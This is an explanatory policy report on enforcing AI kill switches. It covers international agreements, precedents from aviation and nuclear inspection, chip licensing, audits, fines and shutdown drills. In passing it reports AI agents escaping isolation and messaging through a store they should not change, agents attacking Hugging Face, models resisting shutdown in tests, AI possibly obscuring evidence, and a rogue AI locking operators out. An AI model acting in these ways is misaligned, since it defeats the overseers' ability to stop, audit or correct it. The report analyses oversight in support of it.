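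Paid access is easier to fix. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft on human oversight, which is trivial for a developer but discouraging for a citizen who wants to know what the law requires. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission should have given two non-profit organisations access to harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety, because such standards form part of EU law. The ruling should help with access to the finished AI standards once the Commission has cited them, but it helps less with drafts, which readers could still influence.

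The objection that standards bodies have a weak democratic mandate is harder to answer. Supporters can note that elected legislators set the requirement, that the Commission requests the standard and decides whether to cite it, and that the European Parliament or a member state can formally object. These are real checks, but they work best on technical questions. How long a nurse may have to wait for a faulty diagnostic system to stop depends on the software, but also on how much risk patients should bear to keep the system useful, and engineers have no special authority to decide how much risk is acceptable.

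The trading rules show one way to avoid this problem. An expert agency proposed the five-second limit on alerts, but the limit took effect in a binding regulation that anyone can read for free and that either the European Parliament or the member states' governments could have rejected.

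## What could an international agreement do, and who would enforce it?

An international agreement could require member countries to maintain working kill switches for the AI systems on their territory, and set up a procedure for governments to ask one another to use them. No agreement in force does either. National authorities would do most of the enforcement, because international bodies can seldom make a country shut down machines it wants to keep running.

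### Why one country may not be enough

Gervais (2021), in *Towards an effective transnational regulation of AI*, argues that the law should require a kill switch in every AI system. He opposes leaving such rules to each country because AI systems operate in many countries at once, and a country with strict rules may put its own industry at a disadvantage. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, adds that it may be impossible to link a harmful system to any particular country.

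Governments do not need a treaty just because people use models across borders. In June the US government cut off an American company's models for users everywhere, without any foreign government's help. It is harder for a government to stop a dangerous system in another country. Britain could make internet providers block a model hosted in Virginia or Shenzhen, but an agent running there could still attack a British hospital, and only the company or government there could stop it.

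How much acting alone could disadvantage a country also depends on what it requires. Requiring a company to be able to stop its model costs relatively little, so one country can do that alone. Halting a profitable model, or a whole class of training, while foreign rivals continue costs much more. Countries considering a halt face the same choice as Maple and Oak, the two invented firms that each keep running even though they would rather stop.

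### What existing agreements say about stopping

| Instrument | What it says about stopping | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, 1.4(b), as revised in 2024 | People should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways | None; a recommendation |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) | Developers should deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release | None; companies choose whether to follow it |
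| Council of Europe framework convention on AI (2024) | Governments must assess the need for a moratorium or ban on certain uses | Binds states that ratify it, once in force |

The OECD's wording comes closest to describing a kill switch, but it applies only "as appropriate" and does not specify who should control the switch or test it. The Hiroshima code asks developers to look for some of the dangers that raise fears of losing control of AI, such as models that copy themselves or train other models, but it does not ask them to be able to shut a model down.

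The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty in the table. It requires governments to consider banning uses of AI that they find incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but doesn't require them to impose a ban. That duty suits a decision about facial recognition in public squares better than an emergency. Governments may exempt activities that protect national security, and can choose how far to apply the convention's rules to private companies. Research on unreleased systems is outside the convention's scope unless the testing could interfere with the rights and institutions it protects, so lawyers could argue about whether the convention covers tests like OpenAI's in July. The parties report to a conference of members, which can't impose fines.

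Even without a treaty, Chesterman explains, customary international law requires a state to take reasonable care to prevent activities on its territory from harming other states, and to notify those affected if harm occurs. A state that took such care is not responsible for an accident or for what a rogue actor did. A government that learned that an AI agent in one of its data centres was attacking hospitals abroad would therefore probably have to warn those countries. But customary law doesn't set a deadline for the warning or specify whom to contact.

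### What governments agreed in 2026

The call for something stronger came partly from inside the industry. In July, 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Perez, the signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. Neither the statement nor Amodei's September proposal specified how to stop a running system.

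The United States and China held their first AI dialogue shortly before President Trump received President Xi in Washington in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). At the summit, the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House account in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November.

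On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that a summit in Shenzhen the following week would advance the US-China dialogue on AI. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said that a direct channel would let each side alert the other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

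The summit produced less than that. Bessent reported afterwards that both leaders wanted a human involved before any major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Even if both sides keep to it, requiring a person to approve an attack beforehand doesn't provide a way to stop the system afterwards. On 20 November Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of their content, timing or application, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

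The day before, Trump had told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He may see no contradiction, since he could accept a bargain with one rival and still reject rules for everyone. That would leave room for an emergency channel but very little for a global agency. Xi speaks more warmly of international cooperation, but in July he also urged countries to adopt open-source AI, the hardest kind to recall.

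The United Nations has a broader membership and even less power over AI systems in operation. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first meeting scheduled for July 2026 in Geneva. Both are limited to non-military AI. The panel summarises evidence but may not prescribe policy, and neither it nor the dialogue can inspect a company or order it to shut down a system. The United States nevertheless voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026.

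An international agreement could take three main forms: minimum rules that each state applies itself, an emergency channel for coordinating stops, or a treaty body that can verify or order a halt. A single treaty could combine them, but governments would give up very different amounts of control under each.

### Shared minimum rules: how countries ground an aircraft

Civil aviation shows how shared rules can work without an international authority to enforce them. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency, sets standards for matters such as airworthiness and accident investigation. A country that departs from a standard must notify ICAO. National authorities certify aircraft, license airlines and decide whether to ground a plane.

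Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX within five months, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killed 346 people and tested this arrangement.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 March 2019 | The second aircraft crashes in Ethiopia |
| 11 March 2019 | China and Indonesia ground the model; the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tells other authorities it is airworthy |
| 12 March 2019 | Britain and the EU's aviation agency ban it from their airspace |
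| 13 March 2019 | Canada bans it, followed by the United States |
| November 2020 | The FAA lets it return after design changes and new pilot training |
| January 2021 | Canada and the EU let it return, with some conditions of their own |
| January 2023 | A Chinese airline resumes passenger flights |

The FAA had approved the 737 MAX and knew it best, but was among the last major regulators to ground it. It had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Other regulators knew less about the design but grounded it because two new planes had crashed in similar ways. If the Chicago Convention had given the manufacturer's home country the sole power to ground an aircraft, the 737 MAX would have kept flying longer. This is a good reason not to leave AI shutdown entirely to the developer's home government, which may have the best information but also the most to lose from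 a shutdown.

The same independence made the return slower and less uniform. The EU's agency, for example, wanted pilots to have a way to silence a false stall warning, which the FAA had not required. An airline could comply with both sets of conditions because pilots can follow different procedures in different places. A company that runs one AI model worldwide might find it harder to satisfy twenty regulators with different tests for restarting it.

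Europe could protect people in Europe from the 737 MAX by keeping the plane out of its airspace. The comparison with AI fails here because banning a foreign model protects a country's residents as customers, but not as targets of an agent running elsewhere. Shared minimum rules would help with those agents only if the country where they run had promised to stop them and had the means to do so.

ICAO audits its members but cannot fine them, so countries with large markets do much of the enforcement. The FAA assesses whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards. In May 2021 it decided that Mexico's did not, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until the FAA reversed the decision in September 2023. Governments could likewise refuse market access to hosted models from countries that do not test shutdown capabilities. This would put pressure on companies with many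 foreign customers, but not on military laboratories that have none.

Countries would also have to decide where to negotiate, and Gervais compares three routes. A group of like-minded countries could agree fastest, but might then present everyone else with a finished text to take or leave. The World Trade Organization's diverse members have accepted common rules on intellectual property, but its negotiators are mostly trade experts and its starting point is freer trade. A UN treaty would be slower but could include more countries and cover aims beyond trade. For shutdown rules, a like-minded group has another weakness, because the United States and China are not especially like-minded and an agreement that lacked either one would leave out many of the most capable developers.

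Trade agreements could also hinder inspection. Gervais notes that the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada prevents its members from demanding a program's source code as a condition of sale. The same article of the agreement lets regulators obtain the code for a specific investigation, so it would not block an inquiry after an incident. But the ban could be an obstacle to a rule requiring every foreign developer to submit its shutdown code for routine checks.

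### An emergency channel

A channel for coordinated stops would need much less agreement than a common rulebook. Each country would name an office that answers at any hour and promise to warn the others about certain incidents. The nuclear precedent suggests that states can agree to such duties quickly. The Soviet Union did not promptly admit the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, and Swedish nuclear workers detected its fallout before the Soviet government announced it. States adopted a convention on early notification that September, and it took effect in October. Chesterman proposes similar duties for AI and expects states to accept them soon after the first real AI emergency, if not before.

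He does not expect a state to readily admit losing control of an AI system, particularly if it might not be identified as the source. The US-China channel has the same weakness. An alert can also show a rival what a laboratory was testing and how its safeguards failed.

A channel between governments would also need effective reporting rules for companies. If the victim of the July attack on Hugging Face had been Chinese, a call from Beijing on 10 July would have reached an American official who did not yet know whose agents were responsible. It would also help if states followed Chesterman's suggestion and prohibited anyone from deploying an AI system that cannot be traced to an identifiable owner, operator or manufacturer. He thinks a register of every system would be unworkable, and suggests that systems could carry a digital signature instead. A criminal could remove the signature, but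 a test agent that escaped from a large laboratory might still have it.

To be useful, the caller's request would also need to give the times and network addresses of the attack, identify any account involved, and specify whether the receiving government should suspend that account, cut the agent's internet access or shut down a model. The caller would need a way to prove that the request was genuine, since a forged one could switch off a hospital's software. The receiving government would then confirm what it had stopped and keep the logs. It could still refuse, but the caller would know at once to rely on its own defences.

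### An agency that could inspect or order a halt

Chesterman models his proposed International Artificial Intelligence Agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which since 1957 has promoted peaceful nuclear technology and checked that countries do not divert it to weapons. His agency would police a few "red lines", including bans on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control and on AI systems that pose a real risk of being uncontrollable or uncontainable. It would also set safety standards, share information about rogue systems and coordinate the response to emergencies. States would remain the primary actors, so even this agency could not stop a system itself and would ordinarily ask a government to do so.

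A later draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), goes much further. Written by Aaron Scher and colleagues on the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, it proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a facility that inspectors monitor. People could keep using existing models that the coalition considered safe, so the draft is mainly a way to shut down the development of new ones.

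The MIRI team would let members, as a last resort, sabotage or destroy the computing facilities of a country that persisted in dangerous development. This answers the complaint that treaties lack a means of enforcement, but a mistaken accusation could start a war. The team acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

The IAEA's record supports a more modest design. Its inspectors count and seal nuclear material, take samples and compare what they find with what the country has declared. After it emerged in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them, the agency developed an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access to undeclared sites. Each country decides whether to accept it. The IAEA cannot order a reactor to shut down. If its board finds a violation, it can report the country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent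 members can veto action. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Unlike the nuclear inspectorate, an AI agency would have to focus on the leading powers, because they run the most dangerous models. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons, but lets the recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to offer. Chesterman himself notes that the United States and China are especially wary of outside constraint. But the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors visit missile sites from 1988 under a bilateral treaty, which suggests that rivals may find it easier to admit each other's inspectors than those of a global body.

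Inspectors would also need something they could count. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, within about a month. Counting would not reveal the theft of a model's weights, because copying them leaves the original intact, and the copying may take less than a day. Proposals for verifying an AI agreement therefore usually start with AI chips.

### What chips and data centres could report or refuse

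Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which a few companies design and manufacture. Data centres could report how many chips they have, who rents them and how much power they use. Inspectors could compare those reports with sales records and electricity bills. These checks would need little new technology, but small sites are easy to miss. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, no more than some home chargers for electric cars, so the MIRI team's limit would depend on tracking chips from the factory onwards.

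Timing a chip's replies to a trusted server could also help to prove where the chip is. The server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third more slowly, so the realistic limit is 1,000 kilometres. Using several servers can narrow the area. The method can show that a chip is not in a distant country, provided nobody has extracted its key, but it cannot show what the chip is computing.

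To find that out, inspectors could require chips to keep occasional records of their work and then check a random sample. If a company used 5 per cent of the chips in a large data centre for a banned training run, and checking any one of those chips were certain to expose it, a sample of *n* chips would catch the company with probability 1 − 0.95^*n*. Fourteen chips give a 51 per cent chance, just above the level that kept Maple and Oak honest, and sixty give 95 per cent. These figures apply only if the company has declared the data centre, since sampling chips there would not reveal a second, hidden one.

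Some designs would prevent a chip from running without a valid licence. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), James Petrie proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each chip. Each block generates a random number, and an outside authority issues a licence signed for that number. The block checks the signature before it lets the chip run. Old licences don't work because the number changes, so the authority can stop the chip by declining to renew its licence. To run the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to defeat many separate blocks.

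Petrie argues that manufacturers could make these blocks from standard circuit components, but his design is for future chips. It would not cover the chips already in data centres, which will remain useful for years. Location checks are closer to use. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that customers could install and that could indicate which country a chip was in. An optional program that the owner controls helps against smuggling, but it is much weaker evidence of compliance with a treaty than a feature the owner cannot remove.

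The licensing authority would itself be a serious risk. If its servers failor a hacker took them over, data centres around the world might stop at once, including those that hospitals and power companies depend on. If each renewal required signatures from several countries, any one of them could cause a shutdown by withholding its own. Requiring only two out of three signatures would prevent this, but two countries could then act against the third. Countries would have to choose between these rules politically, because cryptography can only implement the rule they choose.

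China has already shown how it might react to an American-controlled off-switch. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contained kill switches and argued that adding them would help hackers. The American and Chinese governments would probably trust a verification system only if both could inspect its design, and Chinese chipmakers would have to build it into their chips too.

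### Are treaties too slow and too weak?

States can take years or decades to negotiate a treaty, and Chesterman concedes that international organisations have responded poorly to new technology. The 1986 notification convention is a counterexample, but it came after a disaster and required governments only to share information. Gervais has a better answer to the fear that a treaty would be out of date by the time it took effect. He argues that patent law has changed little in 200 years because it was written in general terms and courts adapted it to new inventions. A treaty could likewise require a prompt and verified stop and leave the methods to technical standards.

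General terms can also hide disagreement. Because each state must consent, negotiators tend to settle on whatever the most reluctant state will accept. Gervais thinks a single worldwide code of AI ethics would be too vague to be effective, and would rather let countries try different rules while an international observatory reports the results. It helps that shutdown is a narrower subject than ethics. Chesterman observes that countries cooperate best on goals that are narrow and shared, and contrasts the success in protecting the ozone layer with the struggle over climate change. A promise to answer an emergency call and confirm what was stopped is about as narrow as an AI agreement could be, whereas a ban on "uncontrollable" AI would first require the parties to agree on which systems it covered.

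The lack of sanctions is harder to overcome. Chesterman calls the weakness of international law "a feature, not a bug", since stricter treaties would have fewer members. But members can penalise outsiders through trade. The ozone treaty gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade in the banned chemicals with those that had not. An AI agreement could similarly limit access to advanced chips to countries that accept inspection.

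The United States already uses chips as leverage, but not to obtain safety promises. On 16 November, days before the Shenzhen summit, it tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of the chips they could still buy, were trying to build their own, and were probably many years behind. If he is right, Washington has several years in which it could offer access to chips in return for Chinese consent to inspections, but each new restriction gives China another reason to make chips that American rules can't restrict.

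## Which enforcement problems remain whoever writes the rule?

Legislatures, treaty bodies and companies' own safety teams face the same practical obstacles in enforcing a kill-switch rule. Some copies of a model are out of reach, though chip licences may one day let an authority stop machines it cannot otherwise control. Nobody knows whether a switch works until someone tests it. A company may find it cheaper to pay a fine than to comply, and stopping a system can hurt the people who rely on it.

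### Copies nobody can recall

A developer cannot shut down the copies other people run once it has published a model's weights or had them stolen. This matters more when open-weight models are close to hosted ones in skills such as hacking.

If hosted models are far ahead of downloadable ones in a dangerous ability, shutting down the hosted models takes that ability away from most people. If hosted models are only slightly ahead, a shutdown order mainly inconveniences honest customers, because an attacker can use a downloaded model instead. Downloadable models may also gain the ability later, so an order can delay the danger without removing it.

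The best time to act is before a model's weights are published, when the developer can still withhold them and a legislature can require tests. After publication, a government can try to limit distribution. Most people download weights from hubs such as Hugging Face, and Perez found no law aimed at these hubs. The closest is a Chinese rule that requires app stores to refuse or remove offending apps, but it doesn't restrict the underlying models. Requiring hubs to do the same with models would slow new downloads, but existing copies would keep running.

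Prevention also works better than recall for stolen weights. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, it counts as loss of control if a model gains unauthorised access to its own weights, so officials could order a stop before a copy left the company's servers. An order to the developer would not affect a copy that had already left.

Legislators can reduce the remaining risk by requiring cloud companies to stop a dangerous model when they find one. Serving a frontier model to many users takes a lot of chips, which are hard to hide. An international agreement could extend this requirement to data centres abroad. Neither measure would help much against a small group running one copy on its own machines.

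### One agent, several companies

An agent can be hard to stop even when every company involved is willing to help. The Conficker worm, a program that began spreading itself between computers in November 2008, is an example. The body that coordinates internet addresses convened antivirus firms, domain name companies and internet service providers to contain it. Perez quotes a participant who recalled that the group had no power to compel its members, because anyone pushed too hard would have left.

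Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. It does not cover their duties to each other when someone has to stop the system. Legislators could easily add those duties. Standards bodies would then have to design a stop command that the developer's servers, the cloud company and the customer's software all recognise, and companies could write response times into their contracts.

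However, no list of places to stop an agent is likely to be complete. In July, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a shared store of software components they were supposed to read but not change. Perez treats that channel as another place where someone could have interrupted them. It was missing from his list of six places, and no law he surveyed covers it.

### Proving that a switch works

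A written shutdown procedure is weak evidence that a company can stop its system. ITPro reports that 79 per cent of organisations in the Kiteworks survey had no tested way to stop an active agent, well above the 60 per cent Kiteworks had forecast.

A drill is better evidence that a kill switch works. An inspector could send a stop command without warning to a small share of a model's traffic or to a copy doing dummy work. The inspector would measure the time until the last outside action stopped, then check that the backup had taken over and the logs were intact. A second test could use a forged command, which the system should refuse.

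One successful drill is weak evidence that a kill switch works. A switch that fails one time in ten will still pass ten drills in a row about 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10). To rule out a failure rate that high with 95 per cent confidence, an inspector needs 29 consecutive successes. Ruling out a rate of one in a hundred takes 299. At one drill a year, even the first target would take 29 years, during which the developer would have replaced the system many times. Small weekly drills would therefore be much more informative than an annual demonstration. This arithmetic holds only if the system responds to a drill as it would to a real emergency, which is uncertain because some models have resisted shutdown in tests.

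An auditor can check whether a company holds such drills and what the results were. Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, after the state House passed it 110–0 (Carahsoft, *Illinois SB 315*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the annual audits begin a year later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

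The law's other duties may reveal danger sooner. According to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), developers must publish a safety framework and regularly send summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models to the state's emergency management agency. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone's life is in imminent danger. The summaries are needed because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had not released.

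But the audit may not cover the kill switch. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as a compliance audit, so the auditor checks whether the developer does what it is required to do. If neither the law nor the developer's framework requires a tested shutdown, a developer without one could probably pass.

Officials may not see the full results either. DLA Piper (2026) finds that the law gives no state body an explicit right to an unredacted audit report. The developer must keep each report while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so investigators might obtain one through a lawsuit. That would help them assign blame after an accident, but it would not help them find a broken switch beforehand.

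California took a different approach with two laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how outside verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. As CIO Dive describes them, neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. They do more to address another weakness of audits, which is that a company paying for its own inspection has reason to pick a lenient inspector. Combining California's standards with Illinois's duty would work better than either alone.

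Connecticut will run a pilot from 2027 to 2030 in which the state may approve up to five verification organisations, Perez reports. As an incentive, developers that take part may use the results as evidence in some private lawsuits over injury or property damage, but the state cannot use them in its own enforcement. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects to fail can stay out.

Congress could require audits nationwide. The draft bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to be audited twice a year by organisations certified by the federal testing body CAISI, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Their later FRONTIER Act, as introduced, could instead weaken state audits.

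Better audits still depend on trustworthy records. Anthropic acknowledges in its Responsible Scaling Policy that once AI automates research, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might also be good at obscuring evidence. It recommends "very high evidentiary standards" for such analyses. Perez thinks this is a poor response to a system that can tamper with the evidence, and he is right that a higher standard of proof doesn't help if the proof is false. Legislators can give auditors access to original records, and engineers can store those records where the system cannot alter them, but someone with enough skill still has to read them.

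### When would a fine deter?

Suppose a developer has $50 billion in annual revenue, or about $137 million a day. The table compares the fines in the AI Kill Switch Act with the EU's maximum for a company that ignores a request to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

| Penalty | Maximum for this developer | Equivalent in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| US bill, breach of general duties | $2 million a day | About 21 minutes of each day |
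| US bill, defiance of an emergency order | $20 million a day | About 15 per cent of each day |
| EU, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover | $1.5 billion | About 11 days |

The EU's maximum equals 75 days of the higher US fine. Whether the company would obey also depends on the profit it would lose by stopping. If it keeps half of its revenue after paying to run the model, a full shutdown would cost it about $68 million a day. Defying a US order and paying the maximum fine would then leave it $48 million a day better off than complying. The fine would exceed the lost profit only if the company kept less than about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue.

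If officials ordered the company to disable only one capability that brought in a tenth of its revenue, obeying would cost about $7 million a day in profit, well below the $20 million fine. The bill's penalties therefore suit limited orders much better than the total shutdown its title suggests. The EU's maximum fine equals about 22 days of this company's profit. That is more than the company would lose in an 18-day stop, the length of the controls on Anthropic's models in June, but less than it would lose in a two-month stop.

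These are maximums, and a first offence might cost much less. The House bill requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to weigh the company's culpability, its previous violations, its good-faith efforts to comply and whether it disclosed the breach itself. But open defiance is probably not the main danger, because a company that openly defied an order would also risk lawsuits, a court injunction and the loss of its customers. Anthropic obeyed within hours in June, when the government threatened criminal as well as civil penalties.

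A neglected switch is a more likely problem, because outsiders can't see the neglect. Nikki Bhargava of Reed Smith told TechTarget that shutdown functions are costly to build and that existing technology does not necessarily have them. Suppose our developer saves $200 million a year by skimping on them. The lower US fine could reach $730 million over a year, so the expected fine would exceed the saving only if the chance of getting caught were above 27 per cent. Regular audits would raise that chance and strengthen the deterrent without any change to the fine.

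Only legislators can impose these penalties. They could improve on both models by taking all the revenue a system earns while it violates an order, which would remove the gain for a company of any size. A standards body can at most withdraw a certificate, and a treaty works mainly through its members' own laws and markets. No fine will deter a thief with a stolen model, or a government that runs a dangerous system for its own army.

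### What fails when the model stops

Critics make a strong point that one shutdown could interrupt many small businesses at once. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that smaller companies are likely to rely on the same few frontier models, while larger ones can afford to spread their investment. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes a run of outages in November that disrupted email, air travel and banking. The Trump administration denied that they were connected, and they were not AI shutdowns, but they show how much can depend on a few computer systems.

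The usual reply is that officials need not shut everything down. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes the bill's gentler steps, which include moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. After the June order, for example, customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models, which stayed online. But an earlier version may have the same fault as the new one, and officials may have no time for gradual steps during a fast-moving attack.

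Customers may also find that a rival doesn't have enough capacity to take them all. If two developers of equal size each use 80 per cent of their computing capacity and one stops, the other has room for only a quarter of its work. Someone would have to decide whether hospitals come before online shops. Guccione and Gary Barlet of Illumio advise customers to list the AI models their business depends on and test an alternative. This can reduce a customer's own risk, but it can't ensure that the alternative will have room for everyone.

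Popovski, in *AI kill switch no silver bullet*, written for the Governance Institute of Australia, prefers to make shutdowns unnecessary and keep the kill switch as a last resort. He argues that organisations should give each agent only the access it needs, decide in advance which actions require human review, and make named people accountable for it. These measures are sensible, and limiting an agent's access also limits what breaks when it stops, but they cannot replace a switch. In July, OpenAI's agents got out even though the company had meant to keep them isolated from each other.

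### The switch as a target

Anyone who can stop an AI service can also cause an outage, so attackers will want that power. Reason notes that a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly over fears that central control would create a single point of failure. The AI Kill Switch Act partly avoids this problem because each company would keep its own controls and carry out the government's orders. An attacker could still steal a company's controls or impersonate the official who gives the order.

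Requiring two people to approve a stop makes the order harder to forge but slows genuine orders. If each officer is unreachable 5 per cent of the time, and their absences are unrelated, approval will be blocked nearly 10 per cent of the time. Letting any two of three officers approve the stop reduces that to under 1 per cent, and an attacker still has to deceive or bribe two people.

The AI system may itself attack the kill switch. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) dismisses as science fiction a scenario in which a rogue AI changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out the people trying to stop it. But the scenario is a good design test, because a switch behind those same passwords would be useless. Perez argues that the agent should not help judge whether a valid command binds it, or be able to disable the mechanism that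 enforces the command. Standards bodies are best placed to design that separation, while legislators can require it and require someone to test the switch by attacking it before criminals do.

### Perez's proposals

Perez's proposed reforms address several of these problems. He would require every company that controls a place where an agent can be halted to maintain a working stop there and use it when ordered. A plan agreed before deployment would bind all the companies needed to carry out a stop. Only legislators can impose these duties, though standards would have to supply the common commands and time limits. It is unclear who should coordinate the companies during an emergency. A single agency would have to stay in contact with every site, order the steps and confirm each one, and Perez warns that dividing this work among several agencies would make coordination even harder.

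He also wants the agency that oversees a system to have emergency power over infrastructure. It could order cloud providers, model-hosting services and the gateways between agents and their tools to interrupt specified activity when necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm. Each order would give reasons, limit disruption to other users, expire after a short period unless officials showed a fresh need, and name the conditions for restarting and who certifies them. Companies could get a prompt review. These terms would have addressed many of the complaints about the June order, and officials could also use the power to stop hosted copies of an open-weight model. National or EU legislators would have to create the power, an agreement between governments would have to extend it abroad, and officials would still need to find the right server.

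Perez would let customers see the testing records of the high-risk systems they operate. Under current European law, a customer must report a serious incident to the provider first and then to the authorities; Perez would have the customer inform both at the same time. If a customer provided credible evidence, the authority would have to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. Perez would also give outside evaluators enforceable rights to inspect models and challenge a developer's findings. The EU's panel of independent scientists can raise an alert about a general-purpose model but cannot itself compel access. The evaluators Amodei proposed would have employee-level access and a right to publish, but only by contract.

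Employees are another source of evidence. California and Connecticut protect safety staff at frontier developers from retaliation if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. More states could copy these laws without waiting for Congress. Perez does not settle how to oversee the evaluators. This matters because a small group of experts may depend on the same few developers for work.

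His last group of proposals assumes that some stops will fail. Equipment under an agent's control would have a manual switch that anyone nearby could use without a password. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to maintain a minimum service without the AI, such as sorting patients by urgency, authorising payments or supplying water. Regulators in each industry would have to set that minimum, because a hospital and a bank can tolerate very different interruptions. The supervising authority would need a plan that did not rely on the systems it might shut down. Essential records would have copies that the agent could not reach.

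Perez would also delay some of an agent's actions so that a person could cancel them. A bank might hold a large transfer before settling it, and a company might keep deleted files recoverable. This is his only proposal that deals directly with harm that stopping the agent would come too late to prevent, but it would also slow down every agent that was working properly. He would exempt actions that are dangerous to delay. An agent that closes a security hole during an attack needs such an exemption, but someone has to grant it before knowing whether that agent will go wrong.
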